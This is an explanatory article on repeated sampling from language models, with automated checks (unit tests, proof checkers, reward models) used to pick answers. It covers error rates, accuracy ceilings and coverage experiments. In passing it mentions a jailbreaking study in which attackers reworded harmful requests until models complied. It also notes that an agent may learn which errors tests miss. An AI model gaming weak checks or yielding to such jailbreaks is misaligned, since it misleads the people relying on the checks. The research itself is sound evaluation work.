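# Sampling many outputs from a language model and keeping one that passes an automated check

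## How sampling and checking works

Repeated sampling can improve a language model's answers without changing the model. A program asks the model the same question many times, runs an automated check on the answers and keeps one that passes. This can work because a language model chooses its words partly at random, so a model that gets a problem wrong nine times may get it right on the tenth. Researchers have applied the method mostly to code, formal proofs and mathematics problems, where a machine can do at least part of the checking.

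*Monkey Business*, by Brown, Juravsky and colleagues, compares the model to the monkey in the infinite monkey theorem, which hits typewriter keys at random forever and almost surely types the complete works of Shakespeare. The theorem doesn't cover how to find Shakespeare's works in the rest of the monkey's output. In repeated sampling, the automated check finds the output to keep.

The generator is the model, or an agent built on it (a model that uses tools over many turns). Each complete output it samples for a task is a candidate. The oracle, a term from software testing, is the automated check that accepts, rejects or scores each candidate. Most papers on language models call this check a "verifier", and some reserve "oracle" for a check that never errs. A clearer term for a check that accepts every correct candidate and no wrong one is "perfect oracle".

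### From a prompt to an answer

HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python problems, includes a task that asks for a function, `get_positive`, that returns only the positive numbers in a list. Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, use it to show how a wrong program gets through. The steps are these:

1. A program sends the generator a prompt that describes the function.
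2. The generator writes N candidates. It produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, with a probability for every possible next token. A setting called temperature controls the choice. At zero the model always takes the likeliest token and writes much the same function every time. At a positive temperature it draws at random, so the candidates differ. Stroebl and colleagues set the temperature to 0.8 and used at least 200 candidates per HumanEval task.
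3. The oracle gives a verdict on each candidate. For `get_positive` the oracle is the set of unit tests that comes with the task. Each test runs the function on a list and compares the result with the expected one.
4. A selection rule turns the verdicts into one choice. The simplest rule takes the first candidate that passes. Others take the candidate with the highest score, or the answer that most candidates share.
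5. The program returns the chosen candidate, or abstains if the oracle has accepted none.

One candidate, written by the small code model CodeGen-6B, correctly keeps each item greater than zero but wraps it in `int()`, which cuts off everything after the decimal point. Given 2.5, −1 and 4, the function returns 2 and 4. HumanEval's tests for this task contain only integers, which `int()` leaves unchanged, so the oracle accepts the program. Stroebl and colleagues caught the error with HumanEval+, a later version of the benchmark with many more tests, some of which use decimals. HumanEval+ is the reference check here, the stronger standard a study uses to decide whether an accepted candidate is correct.

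The program can also check each output as it is sampled and stop at the first one that passes. Iyengar (2026) points out in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* that with a pass/fail oracle this saves samples without reducing accuracy, because further candidates cannot make the accepted one more likely to be right. Researchers differ more over what to do when nothing passes. Iyengar counts an abstention as a failure. Stroebl and colleagues score it as zero and let a wrong answer score below zero, so abstaining can be the better result. Lu, Teehan and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Verification Pay Off?*, keep the tenth attempt after ten rejections in a row instead of abstaining, so some of the answers they count never passed the check.

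For the method to succeed, the generator has to write at least one correct candidate, and the oracle and selection rule have to pick it out. Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Monkeys*, call these two requirements coverage and precision. Coverage is the fraction of tasks on which at least one of N candidates is correct; many papers write it as pass@N. Iyengar puts the same idea as a product:

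P(success) = P(a correct candidate exists) × P(it is selected, given that it exists)

If every candidate for `get_positive` contained the stray `int()`, even a perfect check could not find a correct one. If half contained it and the other half were correct, a few dozen candidates would almost certainly include a correct one, but the integer-only tests would accept both kinds, so the first accepted candidate would be wrong half the time. Drawing more candidates raises the chance that at least one is correct, but it doesn't improve the tests. The gap between generating a correct candidate and selecting one can be wide. On MATH, a set of mathematics problems, Brown and colleagues found that 10,000 candidates from Llama-3-8B-Instruct included a correct answer for 98.44% of problems, while the best of three common selection methods got about 41% right.

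### What each kind of oracle checks

| Oracle | What it checks | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Unit tests | Whether a program gives the expected output on particular inputs | Behaviour on all other inputs |
| Proof checker | Whether a formal proof establishes a formal statement | Whether that statement says what the person who posed the problem meant |
| Answer matching | Whether the final answer equals a stored reference answer | Flawed reasoning behind a right answer; right answers in unexpected notation; errors in the reference |
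| Vote | Which final answer is most common among the candidates | Correct answers that the generator seldom produces |
| Reward model | How closely a candidate resembles those that its training data marked as good | Wrong answers that look like good ones |
| Language-model judge | Whether a model, on reading the candidate, calls it correct | Errors that the judging model does not notice |

Proof checkers come closest to a perfect oracle, and Stroebl and colleagues classify them as perfect oracles. Gupta and Joshi (2026) note in *Checking the Checkers* that the core of Lean, a widely used proof-checking language, certifies that a proof establishes the formal statement, but someone still has to translate the original problem into that statement correctly.

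Answer matching requires knowing the right answer in advance, so it can't be used on new problems, but it is useful for grading benchmarks and for training. Voting doesn't need an answer key, but a program must be able to compare the final answers, so it works better for arithmetic than for essays. Voting is also an unusual kind of check because it doesn't evaluate any candidate on its own, and it doubles as the rule for selecting an output.

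Reward models are networks trained to score outputs. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) distinguishes outcome reward models, which help choose among final answers, from process reward models, which learn from labels on individual steps, and from generative verifiers, which generate their judgement as text. A language model can also judge outputs without special training. Lu and colleagues, for example, prompt ordinary models to reason about a solution and then write "correct" or "incorrect".

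These oracles tend to err in different directions. Gupta and Joshi reviewed 58 studies of reinforcement learning in which an automated check supplies the reward, and the checks are largely the ones in the table. Answer matching errs mostly by rejecting correct answers. For example, "1/2" and "0.5" are equal, but a program that compares strings may treat them as different. In one audit they cite, four configurations of common mathematics checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of rewrites that were mathematically identical to the reference answer. Unit tests and language-model judges more often err by accepting wrong outputs. There are exceptions, such as a reward model for mathematics that accepted only 2.0% of wrong responses but rejected 39.2% of correct ones. Gupta and Joshi conclude that the direction of error depends more on what an oracle tests and who built it than on the family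 it belongs to.

### Four outcomes and two error measures

A pass/fail oracle has four possible outcomes. Passing a correct candidate is a true acceptance, and rejecting a wrong one is a true rejection. Passing a wrong candidate is a false acceptance, as when the integer tests pass the `int()` version of `get_positive`. Rejecting a correct candidate is a false rejection.

Automated checks often reject correct outputs, even in code. Brown and colleagues ran the tests of CodeContests, a set of competitive programming problems, on solutions that the dataset lists as correct. Of 122 problems with Python solutions, 35 had listed solutions that failed. Some of these problems allow several right outputs while the tests accept only one, and some of the tests use inputs that violate the problem description. On SWE-bench Lite, a collection of real software issues from GitHub, 11.3% of the problems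 had flaky tests, which can pass a program on one run and fail it on the next.

A false rejection is usually less harmful than a false acceptance, because the generator can try again after a rejection, whereas accepting a wrong answer can end the search. False rejections are more harmful when attempts are few. Iyengar found that when a software agent made a single attempt per issue, filtering its patches through a language-model check cut the share of issues resolved from 32.5% to 25.1%, because the check rejected correct patches and the agent had no others to replace them.

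The true acceptance rate, t, is the probability that the oracle accepts a correct candidate. The false acceptance rate, f, is the probability that it accepts a wrong one. A user who receives an accepted answer wants to know the error share among accepted answers, which is the probability that such an answer is wrong. Both measures count the wrong candidates that were accepted, but f divides that count by all wrong candidates, while the error share divides it by all accepted ones. The invented counts below, for 1,000 candidates from each of two generators, show how much the two can differ.

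| | Weaker generator | Stronger generator |
|---|---|---|
| Correct candidates | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong candidates | 900 | 100 |
| Correct and accepted | 100 | 900 |
| Wrong and accepted | 18 | 30 |
| False acceptance rate | 18 of 900 = 2% | 30 of 100 = 30% |
| Error share among accepted answers | 18 of 118 = 15% | 30 of 930 = 3% |

The stronger generator's mistakes get past the oracle fifteen times as often, and its accepted answers are still far more reliable, because it makes so few mistakes to begin with. If p is the solve rate, the probability that one candidate is correct on a given task, then on that task

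error share = f(1 − p) / (tp + f(1 − p))

One minus the error share is the oracle's precision, which is also the accuracy ceiling that selected answers approach as sampling goes on.

Papers call both measures the "false positive rate". Stroebl and colleagues report that weaker models have higher false positive rates, but they measure the share of passing programs that are wrong, which is the error share. Iyengar, using the same released HumanEval data, reports that the false positive rate rises with the strength of the model, from 1.5% for Vicuna-7B to 31% for GPT-4o, and presents this as a replication of Stroebl and colleagues. But Iyengar measures the share of wrong programs that pass, which is the false acceptance rate. The findings are compatible because the error share can fall as the false acceptance rate rises, as in the table. Lu and colleagues define the term as Iyengar does, and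 so do Gupta and Joshi. *Online Verification of Language Model Responses Under Cost Constraints* (2026) uses the plainer names "false-accept" and "false-reject".

### Origins

Checking outputs was difficult long before language models. In 1978, William Howden introduced the term "test oracle" for whatever is used to determine whether a program behaved correctly. Barr, Harman and colleagues surveyed 694 publications on the subject in *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing* (2015). By then, researchers had spent nearly four decades learning to generate test inputs automatically, but had made much less progress on deciding whether the resulting outputs were right. Barr and colleagues call an oracle sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. They measure both properties against a "ground truth" oracle, which is always right but is unavailable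 except in trivial cases.

In automatic program repair, a generate-and-validate system makes many small changes to a faulty program and accepts any patch that passes the test suite. One such system, GenProg, reportedly fixed 55 of 105 bugs. In *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (2015), Qi, Long and colleagues examined the patches and found correct ones for 2 of the 55 bugs. For 37 of them, no reported patch produced the right outputs on the existing tests; some of the test scripts had checked only that the program exited without an error code. Of the 110 GenProg patches that produced the right outputs, 104 amounted to deleting functionality. Qi and colleagues then built Kali, a system that can only remove functionality, and it found correct patches for 3 of the bugs.

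They also repaired the scripts, added tests that exposed the bad patches and reran GenProg on the cases where it had gone wrong. This time it produced no patches. The search may have been inefficient, or the changes GenProg could make may seldom have included a correct patch. In the second case, better tests could only make GenProg return no patch instead of a wrong one.

In *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021), the automated check is itself a trained language model. The team, at OpenAI, collected 8,500 school mathematics problems, sampled 100 solutions to each training problem and labelled each solution correct or incorrect by its final answer alone. They then trained a second model, the verifier, to predict those labels. At test time, the verifier ranked 100 new solutions to each problem and the program returned the top one. This improved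 accuracy about as much as making the generator 30 times larger. One weakness was that solutions that reached the right answer by faulty reasoning counted as correct in training. Another was that accuracy rose only up to about 400 candidates per problem and then began to fall, which Cobbe and colleagues attributed to the growing risk of finding wrong solutions that the verifier ranks highly.

*Competition-Level Code Generation with AlphaCode* (Li, Choi and colleagues, 2022) describes a DeepMind system for programming competitions. AlphaCode sampled up to a million programs per problem, half in Python and half in C++, using varied prompts to keep the programs diverse. The example tests in the problem statement removed about 99% of them, which could still leave tens of thousands. A separate model then generated new test inputs, and the system grouped together programs that gave the same outputs.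 It submitted one program from each group, largest group first, up to a total of ten. The reasoning was that correct programs behave alike, while wrong ones fail in many different ways. The best version solved 34.2% of held-out problems. On roughly a tenth of problems, no sample passed the example tests.

Li and colleagues also examined how often the tests used to grade such systems accept wrong programs. For each dataset, they took 50 problems that one of their smaller models had solved according to the tests, and read one accepted program per problem. The share of these programs that were wrong, which they call the false positive rate, was 30% on HumanEval and 60% on APPS, another programming benchmark. On their own dataset, CodeContests, it was 62% before they generated extra tests and dropped the problems with too few, and 4% afterwards. The 4% rises to 46% if programs that gave the right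 output but ran too slowly are also counted as wrong.

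## Mathematical analysis: how checking errors limit accuracy

### The success formula

Suppose a program works on one task and returns the first candidate that a pass/fail oracle accepts. As before, p is the solve rate, t the true acceptance rate and f the false acceptance rate. On any one sample, the oracle accepts a correct candidate with probability

a = tp

and accepts a candidate of either kind with probability

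s = tp + f(1 − p)

To return a correct answer on the third sample, for example, the program needs two rejections and then an accepted correct candidate, which has probability (1 − s)² × a. Adding up the corresponding terms for samples 1 to N gives a geometric series with the sum

P(correct answer within N samples) = (a/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N)

Iyengar reads the formula as a product of two probabilities. The first, a/s, is the probability that an accepted candidate is correct, and the right-hand factor is the probability that the oracle accepts at least one of N samples. Drawing more samples brings the right-hand factor closer to 1 but does not change a/s, so success levels off at a/s. This accuracy ceiling is 100% if f is zero and lower otherwise.

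The formula also holds for a program that draws all N candidates first and then picks at random among the accepted ones. To prove this, Iyengar imagines that each candidate arrives at a random time between 0 and 1. Every order of arrival is equally likely, so picking an accepted candidate at random is the same as picking the one that arrived earliest. A candidate arriving at time u is both correct and picked with probability a(1 − su)^(N−1), since it must be correct and accepted, and no other accepted candidate can have arrived before it. Averaging this probability over all arrival times and summing over the N candidates gives the formula. The same method works for a mixture of several generators with different rates, but the result is an integral that a computer has to evaluate.

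*When does a scaling result justify a different allocation?* (Emadi, 2026) also gives the probabilities of the other two outcomes. The program returns a wrong answer with probability (f(1 − p)/s) × (1 − (1 − s)^N) and abstains with probability (1 − s)^N. Raising N therefore increases correct and wrong answers in the same proportion. In the paper's example, where p is 20%, t is 90% and f is 5%, about 82% of the returned answers are correct whether N is 1 or 1,000. Raising N turns abstentions into answers, about 18% of which are wrong.

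### Why the same oracle does worse on harder tasks

The ceiling is easier to understand as odds. Dividing the probability of an accepted correct candidate by that of an accepted wrong one gives

odds that an accepted answer is correct = p/(1 − p) × t/f

The odds that a candidate is correct are p/(1 − p) before the check, and the check multiplies them by t/f, the ratio of the oracle's acceptance rate for correct candidates to its acceptance rate for wrong ones. An oracle with t = 100% and f = 5% multiplies the odds by 20. On a task that the generator solves half the time, even odds become 20 to 1, and the ceiling is about 95%. On a task with a solve rate of 1%, odds of 1 to 99 become 20 to 99, and the ceiling is about 17%. The oracle's error rates are the same in both cases, but on the harder task the generator produces 99 wrong candidates for every correct one.

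| Solve rate p | Accuracy ceiling with t = 100%, f = 5% | Average samples until acceptance | t/f needed for a 95% ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 1.9 | 19 |
| 20% | 83% | 4.2 | 76 |
| 10% | 69% | 6.9 | 171 |
| 1% | 17% | 16.8 | 1,881 |

For 95% accuracy on the hardest of these tasks, an oracle that accepts every correct candidate could accept only about one in every 1,900 wrong ones.

The third column is 1/s, as Mukherjee, Bullo and colleagues (2025) prove in *Test-time Verification via Optimal Transport*. It can mislead someone who watches only how quickly answers arrive. With a perfect oracle, a task with a 1% solve rate takes 100 samples on average. With the faulty oracle, the search ends after about 17, usually because the oracle has accepted a wrong candidate.

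Mukherjee and colleagues describe an oracle's quality by t − f, a measure known as Youden's index. A perfect oracle could reach 100% accuracy, and they give the shortfall from that as (1 − p)(1 − p(t − f)/s), which simplifies to the error share. If t equals f, accepted answers are correct no more often than unchecked ones. But t − f alone is a poor guide for choosing between oracles. An oracle with t = 100% and f = 10% has the same index as one with t = 90% and f = 0, yet at a solve rate of 1%, the ceiling is 9% with the first and 100% with the second. The s in the formula accounts for this difference, and the ratio t/f shows it directly.

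### What false rejections cost

In the odds formula, halving t has the same effect as doubling f. But a low t lowers the accuracy ceiling only if f is above zero. If f is zero, an oracle that rejects a fifth of the correct candidates only lengthens the search, from an average of 100 samples to 125 at a solve rate of 1%. If f is 5%, lowering t from 100% to 80% reduces the ceiling by much less than f already has, from 95.2% to 94.1% on the task with even odds and from 16.8% to 13.9% on the task with a 1% solve rate.

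The extra samples can still take a lot of compute. *Harnessing LLMs as Agents* (2026) calculates the average compute needed to get an accepted output when retrying with a perfect oracle. If one check takes v times as much compute as one sample, the average is (1 + v)/p times the compute for one sample, where p is the probability that a sample is correct. A task of n steps takes n times as much when the oracle checks every step. If the checker rejects some correct outputs but accepts no incorrect ones, p becomes tp, where t is the fraction of correct outputs it accepts, so a t of 50% doubles the average compute.

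Bae (2026), in *Give Up to Get More*, tested both kinds of error in a simulation. Many problems shared one budget of attempts, averaging 16 per problem, and a problem left the pool once the oracle accepted an answer to it. Bae measured how many more problems a program solved by using another model's past results to direct attempts at the solvable problems than by taking the unsolved problems in turn. On four hard sets of problems, with average solve rates between 1% and 9%, a false rejection rate of 20% barely reduced this gain. A false acceptance rate of 2% cut it by about 40%, and a rate of 5% removed almost all of it. At that rate, most of the hopeless problems left the pool with a wrong answer, so every strategy ran out of problems to choose among. Bae concludes that f has to be well below the solve rate. The odds formula leads to the same rule, because if t is 100% and f equals p, the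 odds are near 1 to 1 on a hard task, and about half of the accepted answers are wrong.

Extra samples do not help on a task where t is zero, because the oracle then rejects every correct candidate. Stroebl and colleagues mention this possibility but were unsure whether it occurs in practice. It does occur when language models write the checks. *VerifierBench* (2026), a benchmark of model-written programs that check the work of agents, identifies checks that rejected every test case on their task, whether correct or not. These checks produced 87.9% to 96.0% of each model's false rejections. In one batch of 222 checks, 68 to 75 rejected every case, depending on the condition. An average t of 70% could therefore mean that the oracle rejects 30% of correct candidates on every task, which more sampling can overcome. It could also mean that the oracle accepts every correct candidate on 70% of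 tasks and none on the rest, where more sampling does not help.

### Why errors accumulate across tasks

The error share on a single task stays constant as the limit rises, but it grows across a set of tasks. Suppose half the tasks have a solve rate of 50% and half a solve rate of 1%, and the oracle again has t = 100% and f = 5%. With one sample per task, the oracle accepts a candidate on 52.5% of the easy tasks and about 6% of the hard ones. Most accepted answers come from easy tasks, and the error share is 13%. After five samples, nearly every easy task has an accepted answer, so almost all newly accepted answers come from hard tasks, where 83% of accepted answers are wrong. The last column of the table below gives the average score per task when a correct answer is worth 1, an abstention 0 and a wrong answer −4.

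| Limit on samples per task | Tasks with a correct answer | Tasks with a wrong answer | Error share among accepted answers | Average score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 25.5% | 3.7% | 13% | 0.106 |
| 2 | 37.8% | 6.6% | 15% | 0.113 |
| 3 | 43.9% | 9.1% | 17% | 0.075 |
| 5 | 48.7% | 13.3% | 21% | −0.046 |
| 10 | 51.4% | 21.5% | 29% | −0.344 |
| No limit | 56.0% | 44.0% | 44% | −1.199 |

Removing a ten-sample limit adds correct answers on fewer than 5% of tasks and wrong answers on more than 22%. A benchmark that gives zero for both abstentions and wrong answers would show only the added correct answers.

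Answers accepted after more attempts are therefore more likely to be wrong. In this example, an answer that the oracle accepts on the first attempt is wrong 13% of the time. The error rate rises to 55% for answers accepted on the fifth attempt and 82% for those accepted on the tenth.

*Mining or Synthesis?* (Rao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) proves a general version for the selection of training examples. The proof assumes that t is 100%, that f is the same for all problems, and that every solve rate from 0 to 1 is equally likely before any sampling. If the oracle first accepts a candidate on attempt N, the expected probability that the candidate is wrong rises strictly with N. This is because a long run of rejections makes a low solve rate more plausible, and a lower solve rate means a higher error share.

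Rao and colleagues also checked the prediction on real outputs. Qwen3-8B wrote up to eight solutions to each mathematics problem, and a program accepted those whose final answer matched the reference. They grouped the problems by how many attempts it took to get an acceptance, and drew 100 random accepted solutions from each group. Three mathematicians with PhDs reviewed the solutions without knowing which group each came from. They judged 28% to be false acceptances where two attempts had been enough, 35% where it took three or four, and 49% where it took five to eight. With 100 solutions per group, the difference between 28% and 35% could be chance, but the rise to 49% is too large for that. Two language-model judges found the same upward trend in larger samples, but flagged far fewer solutions, only 24% and 13% in the last group. Solve rates may not explain the whole trend, because the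 answer check could also be more lenient on harder problems, which the proof assumes is not the case.

### When another sample is worth drawing

Whether to keep sampling depends on how much harm a wrong answer does. Give each correct answer a benefit of 1 and each accepted error a cost of c, and let an abstention count as zero. If computing is free, another sample pays only if

tp > c × f(1 − p)

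This means the odds that an accepted answer is correct must be greater than c. With c = 4, more than 80% of accepted answers must be correct. If computing costs money, the left side must exceed the right by at least the cost of generating and checking one candidate.

Emadi derives the condition by raising the limit from N to N + 1. The additional sample matters only if the oracle has rejected the first N candidates, so its expected value is

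(1 − s)^N × (tp − c × f(1 − p))

The expression in the second bracket does not depend on N, so on a task with known rates, the program should either keep sampling until the oracle accepts an answer or not start. In Emadi's earlier example with c = 5, about 82% of accepted answers are correct, but the condition requires more than 83%, so each extra sample lowers the expected value even when it is free.

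A limit of two or five samples makes sense only when the difficulty of the task is unknown. Each rejection is then evidence that the task is hard, as long as t is greater than f, because the oracle rejects more often on hard tasks than on easy ones.

In the two-difficulty example with c = 4, a sample is worth 0.5 − 4 × 0.025 = 0.4 on an easy task and 0.01 − 4 × 0.0495 = −0.188 on a hard one. The two kinds of task are equally likely at the start, so the first sample is worth 0.106 on average. After one rejection, the probability that the task is hard rises to 66%, and the next sample is worth only 0.009. After two rejections, the probability is 80% and another sample is worth −0.068. The best limit is therefore two samples, even though this calculation includes no penalty for computing.

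Knowing which tasks are hard would raise the average score more than any choice of sample limit. If the program could tell the two kinds of task apart, it would skip the hard ones and sample the easy ones until the oracle accepted an output, averaging 0.38 per task. With a limit of two samples on every task, it averages 0.11.

Stroebl and colleagues developed this kind of model and set its parameters using rates measured for Llama 3.1 8B on HumanEval. They count 58% of the tasks as easy, with a solve rate of 87%, and 42% as hard, with a solve rate of 13%. They set t to 100% and f to 25%. The best limit is then three samples if the penalty for an error is 0.7, two if it is 1, and one if it is 2. If the penalty is 10, the program should not attempt any task. The model is crude, since real tasks do not come in exactly two difficulties, but it agrees with their direct measurements on HumanEval,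 where the best limit was at most five samples for all four language models at a penalty of 4.

The result is sensitive to c, and Stroebl and colleagues give no evidence for its value in any real deployment. For a programmer who will review the code anyway, a wrong program may waste only a few minutes, but a bug that opens a security hole can do far more harm than a correct program does good. When c = 0, the condition holds whenever p and t are above zero, so the best policy is to sample without limit. Counting an abstention as an ordinary failure is equivalent to setting c = 0. In studies that do this, no smaller limit can beat the largest one tested unless the scoring also penalizes computing.

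### How fast accuracy levels off

Iyengar also proves how quickly success approaches the ceiling as N grows, and the answer depends on how close f comes to zero.

If f is at least some fixed minimum on every task, the success rate approaches its ceiling exponentially as N grows. The remaining gap is at most (1 − m)^N of the ceiling, where m is the smaller of t and the minimum f. If m is 5%, the gap is below 1% of the ceiling after 90 samples, so further sampling adds almost nothing to the success rate.

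If f is very close to zero on some tasks, success can improve for much longer, because on those tasks the oracle may reject wrong candidates for thousands of samples until a correct one turns up. Suppose the fraction of tasks with f below x shrinks in proportion to x^b as x approaches zero. Iyengar can then guarantee only that the gap shrinks about as fast as N^(−b). With b = ½, quadrupling the number of samples halves the guaranteed gap. This is an upper bound on the gap, so the actual curve may flatten sooner, for instance if the tasks with a tiny f are also ones the generator almost never solves.

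Real test suites can combine both situations. When Iyengar ran 80,403 programs on the public tests of CodeContests, f was zero for most tasks and high for a few. More samples can help on most of those tasks, but where f is high, the returned answer is likely to be wrong however many samples are drawn.

With a small number of samples, the ceiling may not be visible. Iyengar shows that the real oracle's success rate is at most N times the average f below that of an oracle with the same t that never accepts a wrong candidate. Given the same candidates, the two oracles can choose differently only if the real one accepts a wrong candidate, and the probability of that is at most N × f. If f averages 0.1%, these errors lower the success rate by at most one percentage point in a trial with ten samples per task. At 1,000 samples the bound is 100 points, which guarantees nothing. A faulty oracle can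 therefore look perfect in a short trial, and its results are weak evidence about a run a hundred times as long.

### Assumptions, and what has to be measured

The derivations assume that, within a single task, the candidates are independent of one another and p, t and f stay fixed during the search. Bae points out that repeated samples from one prompt at a fixed temperature are independent draws from the model's output distribution. If the generator often produces the same wrong answer and the oracle accepts it, f already includes those cases. Independence fails when a later attempt depends on an earlier one, as when an agent reads the error message from a failed test and revises its program. The rates can then change during the search, and f may rise if the agent learns which errors the tests miss. Iyengar adds that the formula also leaves out dependence from duplicated and near-duplicated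 answers, and warns that the resulting bias may be worst at large N.

The formula also applies only to pass/fail verdicts. Iyengar shows that if the program keeps the highest-scoring candidate instead, the ceiling becomes the precision among the top-scoring candidates, which may be higher or lower than a/s. For the same selection rule, *Best of mini-N in-loop Sampling* (2025) derives a probability of accepting a wrong answer that rises with N on hard prompts.

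Average rates can give a misleading estimate of accuracy across a set of tasks, because the rates vary from task to task. Llama-3-8B-Instruct solves MATH problems 27% of the time on average. If every problem had that solve rate, ten samples would include a correct answer for 96% of the problems. Iyengar calculates 61% from the individual solve rates. The figure is lower because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. The oracle's error rates also vary between tasks. A language-model check on software patches was more lenient on easy issues than on hard ones, and allowing for this cut Iyengar's average forecasting error from 5.4 to 2.7 percentage points. Error rates also depend on the generator, as the rise in f from Vicuna-7B to GPT-4o showed, so measurements made with one model may not hold for its successor.

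With good estimates of the rates, the formula predicts success at sample counts far beyond those used to fit it. Iyengar estimated the rates from a small labelled pilot and forecast success at up to 8,192 samples per task on MATH and CodeContests. With a simulated oracle and 32 pilot samples per task, the average error was 1.9 percentage points, against 7.6 for a power law fitted to the pilot results. The simulation favours the formula because the simulated oracle satisfies its assumptions by design. With the real public tests of CodeContests, the formula's advantage was much smaller, with an error of 2.1 points against 2.8 for the power law.

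These rates cannot be estimated from the program's own record of acceptances and rejections. Suppose an oracle accepts 6% of the candidates on a task. It could be a perfect oracle on a task with a solve rate of 6%, so that every accepted answer is correct. It could also be an oracle with f = 5% on a task with a solve rate of 1%, so that 83% of accepted answers are wrong. Both produce the same pattern of acceptances, however many samples the program draws. Distinguishing them requires a reference check on some of the candidates.

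Showing that f is small takes many labelled examples. If an oracle accepts none of n wrong candidates, its false acceptance rate is below about 3/n with 95% confidence. A task with a 1% solve rate requires a ratio of 1,900. Confirming that ratio would take about 5,600 wrong candidates with none accepted, even if the oracle were known to accept every correct one. A stopping rule also needs labelled data, because near the break-even point a small error in the estimate of f changes the decision. *Verify, Repair, Repeat, or Stop?* (2026), which studies agents that repair rejected outputs, derives how many labelled examples are needed to tell which side of the break-even point a task is on, but only for an idealised version of the loop.

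## Sampling experiments: how often a correct answer appears, and at what cost

To measure how solve rates vary in practice, researchers draw many candidates per task and grade every one. They usually report coverage, the share of tasks with at least one correct candidate. Coverage assumes a perfect oracle, because a task counts as solved even if only one candidate in 10,000 is correct and no check available to a user could identify it. Coverage is therefore an upper limit on the success rate of a program with a real oracle.

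### The 2024 experiment

Most later work builds on an experiment by Brown and colleagues. They used five sets of tasks: 128 school-level word problems from GSM8K, 128 harder problems from MATH, 130 formal statements to prove in Lean, the programming problems of CodeContests, and the 300 GitHub issues of SWE-bench Lite. For the first four sets, Llama 3 models with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters wrote 10,000 candidates per problem. For SWE-bench Lite, they used DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct and stopped at 250 candidates per issue, because each candidate is a full run of an agent that searches and edits a codebase.

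Coverage rose with the number of samples on all five tasks. On SWE-bench Lite it went from 15.9% with one attempt to 56% with 250, when the best single-attempt system solved 43%. Newer models have since overtaken all of these systems. Some of the steepest gains were in small models. Gemma-2B's coverage on CodeContests, for example, rose from 0.02% to 7.1%. But none of the eight Pythia models solved a single CodeContests problem in 10,000 attempts, perhaps because their training data contained little code.

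Measuring coverage at, say, 100 samples does not require a new experiment. If a problem has N graded candidates and C of them are correct, the standard estimator is

pass@k = 1 − (ways to choose k of the N − C wrong candidates) / (ways to choose k of all N candidates)

averaged over the problems. Suppose 2 of 10 candidates are correct. There are 120 ways to choose three candidates, and 56 of them contain only wrong ones, so pass@3 is 64/120, or 53%. Putting the observed solve rate of 20% into 1 − (1 − p)³ would give 49%. That shortcut gives too low a value on average, because p is itself an estimate from a few candidates.

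*Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) applies this estimator to 2,048 responses per problem from the 2026 AIME, a mathematics contest, and cautions that a correct answer missing from the sample may be rare rather than impossible. If all 2,048 responses to a problem are wrong, the solve rate could still be as high as about 0.15%, at 95% confidence.

### Why the gains come slowly

Brown and colleagues found that coverage after k samples often follows

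coverage ≈ exp(a × k^b)

where a and b are constants fitted to each model and task. On a rising curve of this kind both are negative, so k^b shrinks towards zero and coverage approaches 100%. That limit comes from the choice of formula, and the data cannot confirm it. The fit was also imperfect, most visibly for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on the Lean problems. Once coverage is high, the formula implies that the unsolved fraction shrinks roughly as a power of k.

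A power law is surprising here because the chance that every attempt at a given problem fails is (1 − p)^k, which falls exponentially. With a solve rate p of 10%, 100 attempts all fail about once in 38,000 trials. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, traced the slower fall in the average failure rate to uneven difficulty. If solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average chance of failing k times is 1/(k + 1), which is 9% after ten attempts and 1% after 100. The chance of failure still falls exponentially on each problem, but nearly all the problems left unsolved after 100 attempts have very low solve rates.

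They prove, under mild conditions, that the unsolved fraction shrinks as k^(−b), with b now positive, if and only if the density of solve rates p near zero is proportional to p^(b−1). Solve rates of the Pythia models on MATH had roughly this shape, as did success rates in a jailbreaking study where attackers varied a harmful request until a model complied. Llama 3 8B was an exception in the jailbreaking data. Every request succeeded against it within the sampling budget, so there was no tail of very hard cases, and the success rate rose faster than a power law.

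Halving the unsolved fraction takes 2^(1/b) times as many samples, where b is the exponent. In *More Bang for the Buck*, Meir, Keidar and colleagues (2026) estimate b at 0.34 for Llama-3.1-8B on HumanEval and at 0.12 for the SWE-bench Lite runs of Brown and colleagues. At those values, halving the unsolved fraction takes about 8 times as many samples on HumanEval and over 300 times as many on SWE-bench Lite. The raw SWE-bench Lite results are consistent with this, since 250 attempts per issue reduced the unsolved fraction by slightly less than half, from 84% to 44%.

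In Iyengar's calculation for Llama-3-8B-Instruct on MATH, the average solve rate was 27%, and coverage after ten attempts was 61%. Coverage would have been 96% if every problem had that average solve rate, but the model almost never solves 44 of the 128 problems. By the tenth attempt it has solved nearly all of the other 84, which make up 66% of the set, so later gains come mostly from those 44. Coverage reaches 83% at 100 attempts and 98% at 10,000. Going from ten attempts to 10,000 therefore adds 37 percentage points, slightly more than the 34 added by going from one to ten.

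Differences in difficulty between problems could also be used to forecast coverage. Schaeffer and colleagues fit a distribution to the solve rates of individual problems, including the number of problems not yet solved, and use it to calculate the rest of the coverage curve. On simulated data, this method estimated the exponent with about a tenth of the error of fitting a line to the coverage curve. The advantage may not carry over to real data. Iyengar also modelled the distribution of difficulty and, for coverage alone, found no improvement over fitting a power law.

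### What newer models show

In October 2025 the research group Epoch AI ran GPT-5 32 times on 290 hard, mostly unpublished mathematics problems from the FrontierMath benchmark. It also graded 16 runs of ChatGPT Agent, which could search the web. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today’s models* (2025) gives the coverage:

| Runs | GPT-5 | ChatGPT Agent |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 29% | 27% |
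| 2 | 35% | 34% |
| 4 | 39% | 40% |
| 8 | 43% | 45% |
| 16 | 45% | 49% |
| 32 | 46% | not run |

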